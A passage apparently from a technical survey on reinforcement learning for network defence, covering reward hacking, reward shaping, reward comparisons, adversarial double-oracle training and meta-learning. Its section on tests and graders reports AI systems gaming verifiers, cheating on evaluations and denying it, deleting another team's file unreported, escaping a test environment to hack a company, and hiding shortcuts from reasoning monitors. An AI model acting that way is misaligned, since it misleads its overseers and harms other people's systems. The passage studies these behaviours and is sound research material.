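In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that earns more under it is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Whether leaving something out of a reward is harmful thus depends on how much the omitted parts matter together.

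For most learned policies the general result is discouraging. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The reason is that return is linear. It equals the reward for each combination of state and action, multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to produce that combination, and added up. One can picture policies as points on a map and a reward as a direction in which return increases. If two rewards point in different directions, some small move on the map raises one return and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies the map has gaps, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the points don't all lie on one line. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that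 condition to the original theorem.)

A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In the single-host example, with c = 1 and an attacker who returns half the time, a policy that restores the host in every step, needed or not, keeps it clean and averages −1. A policy that skips one necessary restoration in ten leaves the host compromised in about 5% of steps and averages about −0.53. If a clean host is all that matters, the reward is hackable, because the worse policy scores higher. Yet the policy with the highest proxy return restores the host every time it is compromised.

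Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to what a security team needs to know, since the team could use its existing playbook as the reference policy.

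Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which five of nine hand-made proxy rewards led to reward hacking. They also describe runs in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

### Dense rewards and shaping

A *sparse* reward is zero except in a few situations, such as when the attacker disrupts a critical server. An untrained agent may take a long time to reach one of those situations, and until then it learns nothing. A *dense* reward gives feedback at nearly every step, which usually speeds up learning, but the designer has to choose reward values for many more situations.

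Yawning Titan's standard reward, for instance, includes −1 for restoring a machine, −8 for adding a deceptive one, −10 for isolating one and +0.5 for doing nothing. It penalises compromised machines only when they make up more than 30% of the network. On these terms alone, a defender of a ten-machine network earns 0.5 points per step for doing nothing while an intruder holds three machines. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values.

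*Reward shaping* adds rewards for progress, which can encourage the wrong behaviour. A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. Similarly, a defender rewarded for each intruder it removed could increase its reward by letting intruders back in and removing them again.

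Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the lecture explains, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

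Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. As the number of steps grows, the term for the last state approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose a clean host has a potential of 3, a compromised one has 0, and γ is 0.99. Removing an intruder adds 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to the reward. Letting it back in one step later subtracts 3, which discounting reduces to 2.97, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle. In short episodes, the final state's potential still affects the total reward, because γ¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37 even after 100 steps. The designer should therefore set the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

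Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a value-based learner, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial value estimates, so it gives the agent a better first guess. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state. Nobody knows that return in advance, but a rough estimate can help.

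Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether suitable potentials exist for network defence, where the defender sees only part of the state. The cancellation doesn't depend on what the agent sees, so a simulator could compute potentials from the true state during training. Finding potentials that help is probably harder. Shaping also preserves any flaw in the original reward. If the best policy under that reward ignores the intruder, the best policy under the shaped reward will too.

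### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters by training otherwise identical defenders on five rewards:

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the office subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
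| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | As dense negative, with penalties of 0.5 for restoring, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

The Yawning Titan networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines in a line. Attacks always succeeded, but the attacker skipped about one turn in ten. Depending on the experiment, the attacker moved first in each step, the defender moved first, or the order alternated, which sometimes gave the attacker two moves in a row. For every combination, Bates and colleagues ran the training 25 times and tested each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

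Returns under different rewards aren't comparable, so the researchers used a common *ground-truth score*, which also counts intrusions that the simulators' usual records miss. Suppose two machines are compromised, the attacker takes a third, and the defender restores one in the same step. The simulator records two compromised machines at the end of the step, but the ground-truth score uses three, the highest number during the step. The table gives the average score per step for agents trained with PPO, and the average for the worst 5% of results, a measure called conditional value at risk. Lower scores are better.

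| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive-negative reward led to about a third as many compromised machines as either dense reward. One of the supporting tables mistakenly lists an impossible average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five. The overall figure of 6.21 seems not to include this error, because 6.21 implies an average of about 1.65 for that network. The figures for the simpler dense reward are consistent and support the same conclusion.

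The MiniCAGE advantage is much smaller. Judging from the confidence intervals, the difference between 1.29 and 1.41 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. DQN agents showed a similar difference (1.48 against 1.57). The difference between 1.35 and 1.41 could easily be chance.

The results for 50 machines help to explain the gap in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moves first, it takes a machine in nine steps out of ten. The defender's best policy is to restore the machine at once, which gives a score of 0.9. Agents learned this policy in all 25 runs with each of the two rewards that include a bonus for a clean network, but in none of the runs with the dense rewards. The policy is also the best one under the dense negative reward, because it leaves no machine compromised at the end of any step. The agents trained with that reward therefore failed to learn the best policy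 for an adequate reward, rather than hacking a bad one.

Part of the trouble may be the size of the dense negative reward, which can reach −50 in a single step in a network of 50 machines. Bates and colleagues found that merely adding a constant to the sparse positive reward could disrupt PPO, because large errors in the value estimates crowded out the updates to the policy. Using separate networks for the policy and the value estimates, with some further tuning, largely solved this. The researchers didn't search for the best settings in the main experiments, so rescaled dense rewards might have done better.

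They did rule out one explanation, that agents learn better from positive numbers. In a network of ten machines, they subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other state −1. With alternating turns and decoys available, the score worsened from 0.99 to 1.22, still far better than the 6.33 of the dense negative reward. The shifted reward penalises every step with an intrusion, so it isn't sparse in the usual sense. The benefit seems to come from the all-or-nothing distinction between a clean network and a compromised one.

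Training was unreliable even with the better rewards. With 50 machines and alternating turns, agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 18 compromised machines, although the best run averaged 0.94.

### The case against the sparse reward

In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the sparse positive reward did better on average than agents trained on the standard reward, but their tail result was clearly worse (3.11 against 2.02). They also allowed 0.28 disruptions of the operational server per episode, compared with 0.03 for agents trained on the standard reward. The standard reward therefore produced the better defender for an organisation whose main concern is keeping the factory running.

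Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse agents because these agents kept the attacker near the edge of the network. Per episode, the attacker gained full control of a middle server 1.3 times against the sparse positive agents and 21.8 times against the standard ones. Bates and colleagues consider sacrificing servers to protect one target untenable in practice. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what the network is for, which comparing scores can't settle.

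On the standard CAGE 2 reward, the agents trained with sparse positive rewards had a worse mean (−1.37 per step against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the low mean to disruptions of the operational server. However, at a penalty of 10 points each, 0.28 disruptions per episode would lower the mean by only 0.03 points per step. Either something else caused most of the difference, or the reward and disruption figures describe different policies.

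The sparse negative reward in MiniCAGE is the most direct, penalising only disruption of the operational server. Agents trained with it allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, more than any others. An agent learns from this reward only when it fails, so as it improves, it receives less information about what to do better.

The sparse positive reward avoids this problem partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. Even an agent acting at random earns rewards in its first steps, and it then learns which actions keep earning them. If episodes started with an intruder on several machines, the agent would have to clean up the whole network before earning anything. With CAGE 2's 145 actions, an agent choosing at random would complete a particular five-action sequence about once in 64 billion attempts. A dense reward would give it credit for each machine it cleaned. Bates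 and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to tasks without a clean start, which would include responding to a break-in that has already spread.

The ground-truth score used by Bates and colleagues is also a proxy, since it counts compromised machines and ignores disruption to users. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the agents with the best scores restored a machine in all 100 steps, which a real organisation would find intolerable. Bates and colleagues write that sparse rewards lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly even without a penalty. This holds in MiniCAGE but not in that Yawning Titan setting. In MiniCAGE, agents trained with the sparse positive reward restored machines 66 times per episode, compared with 86 times for those trained with the standard reward.

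### Tests and graders as rewards

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a program called a *verifier*. It runs the model's code against a set of tests, or compares an answer with a known solution, and gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure. Passing the tests is only a proxy for correctness, because code can pass and still fail on inputs the tests omit.

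*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when such training makes a model worse. If p is the share of responses that pass and h is the share of passing responses that are wrong, the reward depends only on p, while the share of correct responses is p(1 − h). If p rises from 50% to 60% and h rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward goes up, but correct responses fall from 45% to 42%. The problem can get worse over time because the model generates its own training examples, so the more wrong answers it gets past the verifier, the more strongly training reinforces them.

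Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all passing responses are correct or some are wrong, so training runs identically and leaves the same record. Detecting the errors requires independent information about correctness, such as an expert's check of some passing responses. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the trend.

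Habits learned from flawed rewards can persist after training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the prompt explains that the grader checks only the format of the answers. A model cheats if it makes up an answer without reporting the problem. They compared four openly available models with later versions trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase came from greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Explicit instructions not to exploit the setting reduced cheating substantially but didn't stop it.

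Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report agents' cheating rates, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

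| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and keeps them private, so rates on other tasks may differ. Still, the range shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model.

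Security tasks have produced some of the clearest cases. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published the same month, reported that all five leading models Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

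Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search that text for signs of cheating. Penalising the signs they find is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion therefore didn't show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The penalty had turned the written reasoning into another proxy and made it less useful for monitoring.

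### Checking a reward

Designers can test a reward before any training by writing deliberately bad policies and calculating the reward each would earn. For a network defender, obvious candidates are doing nothing, restoring a machine at every step, isolating everything, and repeatedly letting an intruder in and removing it. In the single-host example, with c = 2 and an attacker who always returns, doing nothing earns −1.9 per step and restoring at every step earns −2.

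Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used this method on a simulated cleaning robot. A sensor rewards the robot for each square that doesn't look dirty, and the robot can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Osei wrote one policy that always hides dirt and another that always bins it, and ran both on 20 random layouts. They earned almost the same proxy reward, 24.0 and 23.9, but the hiding policy disposed of no dirt, while the other disposed of 3.6 pieces out of 4. A DQN agent then trained on one layout earned 23 and disposed of nothing, as this comparison suggested it might.

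Osei then added penalties for hiding dirt and for picking it up without delivering it. The retrained agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei concludes that the penalties eliminated the gaming, but also reports that the agent ended the test episode carrying a piece it hadn't delivered, which is one of the two behaviours the penalties targeted. Penalties also cover only the exploits the designer has thought of. Designers can instead forbid certain actions outright.

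Training will sometimes find an exploit that nobody thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. Replaying the episodes with the highest rewards, and those that follow a sudden jump in reward, can help developers find such exploits. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive agents that moved second earned a perfect 100 points per episode, and a single replay would show them restoring a machine at every step.

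Designers should also score the outcomes they care about separately from the reward. For a network defender, these would include machines compromised at any point in a step, disruptions of critical servers, and working time lost by users. Designers should report these scores side by side rather than add them up, because a total needs weights, which can be wrong in the same way as the reward. Some outcomes can be measured only in a simulator. The ground-truth score, for example, requires knowing every compromised machine, which no live defender does. For a language model, designers can instead have experts check a random sample of the answers that passed. If designers keep adjusting the reward until the separate scores look good, those scores become part of the proxy, and the final test will need new scenarios.

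## Training against opponents that adapt

A defender learns only from the attacks it meets in training. In most of the experiments described so far, those attacks follow a script that doesn't change when the defender learns to counter it. In a POMDP, the script is part of the transition probabilities, which are fixed. If the attacker always takes the same route to the operational server, training rewards the defender for blocking that route and teaches it little about the others.

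Kiely and colleagues found that one of the leading defenders in the CAGE 2 competition used a different mix of actions against each scripted attacker, matching how that attacker was designed to behave. The winning entry, CardiffUni, used one policy trained against the scripted attacker B-line, another trained against the scripted attacker Meander, and a hand-written rule to choose between them. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained a new attacker against CardiffUni, using only the attacker actions in the original game. B-line and Meander had a success rate of zero against CardiffUni, but the trained attacker disrupted the operational server in 66% of all steps.

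KEEP, whose CAGE 4 version appeared earlier, was less brittle. It also trained against the two scripts, but an attacker trained in the same way never disrupted its operational server. KEEP still lost about 42 points per episode to this attacker, compared with 15 to B-line and 17 to Meander.

### A game with two assets

A small game shows what a defender should aim for when its opponent can adapt. An organisation has two assets, A and B, and can protect only one at a time. The attacker picks a target without knowing which one is protected. The table gives the attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*.

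| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 0 | 3 |
| Protect B | 6 | 0 |

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest return against a given opponent. Against a script that always attacks A, the best response is to always protect A, which loses nothing. But an attacker that adapts will switch to B and gain 3 every time. Always protecting B is worse, because it loses 6 whenever the attacker chooses A.

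The defender can do better by choosing at random which target to protect. If it protects A with probability p, an attack on A gains 6(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains 3p. When p is 2/3, the attacker gains 2 on average from either target. At any other value of p, the attacker can gain more than 2 by choosing the better target. At p = 1/2, for example, an attack on A gains 3. So 2 is the lowest expected loss that the defender can guarantee.

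The general form of this aim is the *minimax* objective. If J(π, ν) is the defender's average return when its policy π meets the attacker's policy ν, the defender looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over ν of J(π, ν)]

The inner minimum finds the attacker that does the most harm to a given defender, and the outer maximum then finds the defender that does best against its own worst attacker.

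The attacker's best mix is to attack A one-third and B two-thirds of the time. The attacker targets B more often, even though it is less valuable, because the defender protects it less often. The two mixes form an *equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

*Exploitability* measures the distance from equilibrium. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) defines it as the most either side could gain by switching to a best response while the other side keeps its strategy. If the defender always protects A and the attacker always attacks A, the attacker could gain 3 by switching, so the exploitability is 3. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a policy's worst-case return with the best worst-case return available to any policy. By that definition, always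 protecting A has an exploitability of 3 − 2 = 1. Exploitability figures based on different definitions therefore aren't comparable.

### Choosing the training opponents

The simplest improvement on a single scripted attacker is to draw one at random from several for each episode. This helps if the defender can recognise the script from its first moves, or if one response works against several scripts, but it doesn't guarantee a good worst case. Suppose half the scripts attack A and half attack B. Protecting A then loses 1.5 on average and protecting B loses 3, so the trained defender again always protects A. Even training against the attacker's equilibrium mix wouldn't by itself teach the right policy, because every defence loses 2 against that mix and training would not favour any of them.

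In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) varied the network, the behaviour of ordinary users and the defender's goals as well as the attackers, and adjusted the choice of tasks as the agent improved. Agents trained this way needed fewer steps to reach a useful policy than agents trained on a single task, and coped better with conditions they had not seen in training. The researchers leave open which mixture of tasks works best.

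Alternating training replaces the scripts with an attacker that learns. The defender trains against the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the new defender, and the process repeats. In the two-asset game, this produces a cycle. When the defender protects A, the attacker learns to attack B. The defender then learns to protect B, and the attacker switches back to A. Each round of training succeeds against the current opponent, but neither side gets closer to equilibrium. A neural network may also forget how to handle earlier opponents, because training against the latest one changes the same weights.

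In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025), Shahid, Ishum and colleagues trained two DQN agents against each other in a simulation of brute-force attacks on a network service. They found that learning was stable only with careful reward shaping and a suitable training schedule. Agents that learn together can also become too specialised to each other's behaviour, a problem that *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured and described as severe.

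Keeping a population of past opponents reduces both cycling and forgetting, because the defender continues to face attackers it has already learned to stop. In a zero-sum game with a short list of strategies, if each side responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far, the long-run averages of their play approach equilibrium. But the designer still has to choose how often to use each opponent in the population, and equal shares are as arbitrary as the half-and-half mixture of scripts.

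The *double-oracle* method calculates those shares. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced it in 2003, using the example of a robot that plans a route while an adversary decides where to place sensors. Each side starts with a few strategies and repeatedly adds a best response to the other side's current mix. In the two-asset game, the method works as follows:

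1. The defender starts with "protect A" and the attacker with "attack A". The defender loses nothing.
2. The attacker's best response is "attack B", which joins its list. The defender has nothing better to add.
3. In the enlarged game, the attacker always attacks B and the defender loses 3. The defender's best response is "protect B", which joins its list.
4. With two strategies on each side, the equilibrium is the one calculated above, with a loss of 2. Neither side can improve on it, so the method stops.

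The finished defender is a set of policies, each with a probability. It draws one at the start of each episode, so an attacker can't know in advance which policy it will face.

### Double oracle on simulated networks

On a network, each strategy is a complete trained policy, and measuring how well it does against another requires running the simulator. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* adapted double oracle to this case under the name policy-space response oracles. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponent's current mix of policies. The new policy then plays against every policy on the other side, and the results go into a table like the one for the two assets. A standard solver finds the equilibrium of that table in milliseconds.

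The other steps require a lot of computation. Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker for 1.25 million steps and repeated the training four times to select the best attacker. The method may also need many rounds, and for some partially observable games the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Finding a best response is even harder if a player can act on several machines at once. Fifty machines have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, too many for an ordinary value-based agent to compare. *CyGym* (2025) uses learned value estimates to guide a search through the subsets, so the agent doesn't have to examine them all.

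The table of results also grows quickly. With 20 policies on each side there are 400 pairings, and adding one policy to each side creates 41 more, each of which needs many simulated episodes. Lanier and colleagues reduce the number of simulations by running only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest with a model trained on earlier results. On two cyber-defence simulators, their method found the least exploitable equilibria when the fewest simulations were allowed. They still choose some pairings at random, because the model can't be used to identify its own errors on pairings that haven't been simulated.

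*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applied double oracle to learned network defenders and used potential-based shaping to find best responses faster. Shaping works well with double oracle because the opponent's mix stays fixed while a best response trains. The cancellation explained earlier therefore applies, and the best response under the shaped reward is also a best response under the original one. The researchers also let several learning algorithms supply responses, so they could compare the algorithms within one game.

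*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for a framework of this kind developed by the defence company BAE Systems. The results include exploitability, which is the attacker's gain from switching to the best attack that training can find. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in another simulator, PrimAITE. Miles interprets the negative figure as showing that the attacker could not win.

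That conclusion is too strong. A true best response can't do worse than the attacker's current strategy, because the attacker could keep that strategy. A figure of −12.50 means training failed to find an attack as good as the existing ones. The defender had become harder for this search to beat, but a better search might still find a weakness.

### Attackers with new capabilities

Potteiger and colleagues also studied attackers that acquire capabilities the defender has never encountered. They added two attacker actions to CAGE 2. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender but prevents the attacker from making progress on that machine while the flood lasts. The other is a stealthy break-in that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary break-in.

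The attackers had to learn to use these actions well because no script existed for doing so. CAGE 2's built-in reward gives an attacker little feedback on its progress, so the researchers wrote a *reward behaviour tree*, a list of stages that rewards the attacker for completing each one. When flooding is available, the attacker must first flood at least three machines, then break into a middle server, reach the operational server and keep disrupting it.

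Against CardiffUni in the original game, the attacker trained with the tree disrupted the operational server in 66% of steps, compared with only 3% for an attacker trained on CAGE 2's reward. A designer who tested CardiffUni only against the second attacker would have thought it nearly secure.

Next, the researchers retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripted ones, B-line and Meander. They included the scripts to help keep it from forgetting how to defend against them. The table shows KEEP's average reward over 1,000 episodes. Before retraining, its scores against B-line (−14.9) and Meander (−16.8) were the same in every version of the game, because the scripts don't use the new actions.

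| New attacker actions | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy break-in | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Retraining removed most of the damage done with the new actions. The share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server fell from 71% to 8% with stealthy break-ins, from 43% to zero with flooding, and from 63% to zero with both actions. Performance against the original attackers got somewhat worse. Losses rose by 12–29% against Meander and by 19–67% against B-line, although Potteiger and colleagues call the decline marginal. These increases are small compared with the hundreds of points recovered, and neither scripted attacker disrupted the operational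 server. Still, an organisation that mostly faces simple attacks would have a somewhat weaker defence day to day in exchange for protection against the new actions.

The more serious limitation is that the retrained defender was tested against the same learned attacker it had trained against. The experiment runs only one round of alternating training. In the two-asset game, a defender retrained against attacks on B loses nothing to those attacks but loses 6 when the attacker returns to A. Measuring exploitability would require training a new attacker against the retrained defender. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses this kind of test on simulated robots, freezing the trained agent and then training a new adversary to make it fail.

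The learned attackers weren't the strongest possible either. Against KEEP, the attacker with both new actions disrupted the operational server in 63% of steps, compared with 71% for the attacker with only stealthy break-ins, even though it could have ignored the flooding action. This may be because the tree rewards flooding first.

All these attackers can also choose only from actions that someone has programmed. Potteiger and colleagues' attackers found new ways to use flooding and stealth, but they couldn't have invented either. If a simulator has no action for stealing a backup or bribing an employee, its equilibrium offers no protection against those attacks, however low its exploitability.

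### The worst attacker or a plausible one

Minimax training is also common in robotics, where the opponent may represent bad luck rather than an enemy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains an agent, called the protagonist, alongside an adversary that receives more reward the worse the protagonist does. According to *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the adversary searches for the sequences of events that give the protagonist the lowest rewards, which prepares the protagonist for differences between training and use.

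Training for the worst case can make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues point out that such agents often do less well when attacks are weak or absent. They add that real attacks are often weaker than the worst case. An attacker who wants to feed an agent false readings, for instance, may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly the attacker can interfere. Finding the optimal attack is also difficult, particularly with limited computing power.

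In the two-asset game, the cautious choice is the equilibrium defence, which loses 2 on average whichever asset the attacker chooses. If reports of past incidents justify assuming that at least half of all attacks target A, always protecting A loses at most 1.5 on average. But if that assumption is wrong and every attack targets B, the same policy loses 3. The better choice depends on how reliable the reports are and whether the attacker can find out what the defender has assumed.

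An overly strong adversary can also prevent learning. If a simulated intruder retook every machine at once and never triggered an alert, every defence would do about equally badly, and the rewards would give the defender almost nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of each attack so that the agent can still complete its task. Agents trained with intermediate settings withstood a wide range of attacks and kept their ordinary performance. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that also outperformed competing methods both with and without attacks. Caution therefore need not reduce ordinary performance, although both papers study disturbances to an agent's inputs or actions, not intruders moving through a network.

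Another reason to use plausible attackers in network defence is that real intruders have their own aims. The defender in CAGE 2 loses a point whenever it restores a machine. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain that point, so it could raise its score by provoking needless restorations without getting near the operational server. Some saboteurs might want that, but a thief wouldn't. Potteiger and colleagues left the restoration penalty out of their attacker's reward for CAGE 2.

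Miles describes a way to build such aims into training. Specialists at the telecoms company BT who carry out authorised attacks helped define several strategies, including reaching a target as fast as possible, staying hidden and spreading as widely as possible. The developers turned these strategies into rewards for attacker agents. These agents can still discover moves that their designers didn't expect, but they pursue goals a real intruder might have.

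Designers may have too narrow an idea of which attackers are plausible. Miles argues that military networks are more likely to face novel attacks, because their adversaries have more money and expertise, and that defenders in the field may be difficult to retrain. These are reasons to train against a wider range of attackers, with more access and skill than past incidents suggest. Designers can still use double oracle within that range to prepare the defender for the worst attacker they consider possible, not just the ones they thought to script.

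Liu and colleagues train a set of policies rather than commit to one level of caution. They discard any policy that a mix of the others can match against every attacker. During use, the agent shifts towards the policies that have earned the most reward so far. On a live network, this would require a trustworthy reward after each episode, which is hard to obtain when the defender can't see every compromised machine.

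## Using meta-learning to adapt to new networks and attackers

A defender trained by the methods described so far has fixed weights. Its operators can retrain it if its network gains a subnet or its attackers learn a new technique, but retraining is slow. One training run takes 12,500 episodes with the settings that Potteiger and colleagues list.

People need far less practice than reinforcement learning agents to learn a new task. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) cites a comparison on the Atari game Frostbite, in which human beginners made significant progress in 15 minutes, while a descendant of DQN needed more than 1,000 times as much experience to reach the same score. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people already have skills learned elsewhere. Meta-learning tries to give an agent a similar head start by training it on many related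 tasks, so that it can learn a new one from little experience.

### The inner and outer loops

Meta-learning has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task using a small amount of experience from that task, called the *support data*. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted agent does on fresh experience from the same task, called the *query data*, and changes the agent's starting point so that the next adaptation works better. For a network defender, each task could be a different network or a different type of attacker.

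The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Here the starting point is the policy's initial weights, θ. Each task i has a loss Lᵢ, which in reinforcement learning is the average return with its sign reversed. One inner step changes the weights to

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

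The gradient ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the inner step size. MAML looks for the θ that minimises the total loss *after* this step:

Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) = Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

The outer loop moves θ towards that minimum with its own step size, β:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The outer gradient is taken with respect to the original θ, so it must also include the effect of θ on the inner step. This requires second derivatives and extra computation.

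In reinforcement learning, the agent plays several episodes with its initial weights, takes the inner step, and plays new episodes with the adapted weights. Each further inner step also needs new episodes, because a policy-gradient method learns from the current policy's behaviour.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a policy has a single weight θ, and the loss on a task is (θ − c)²/2, where c is the best value for that task. The two training tasks have c = 0 and c = 4, and the inner step size α is 0.5. The gradient is θ − c, so one inner step moves θ halfway to c and cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value.

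After that step, the loss is (θ − c)²/8, and its gradient with respect to the original θ is (θ − c)/4. If the outer loop starts from θ = 0, the gradients for the two tasks are 0 and −1. With β = 1, the first three outer updates move θ to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and θ gradually approaches 2. From θ = 2, a single inner step cuts the loss on either task from 2 to 0.5.

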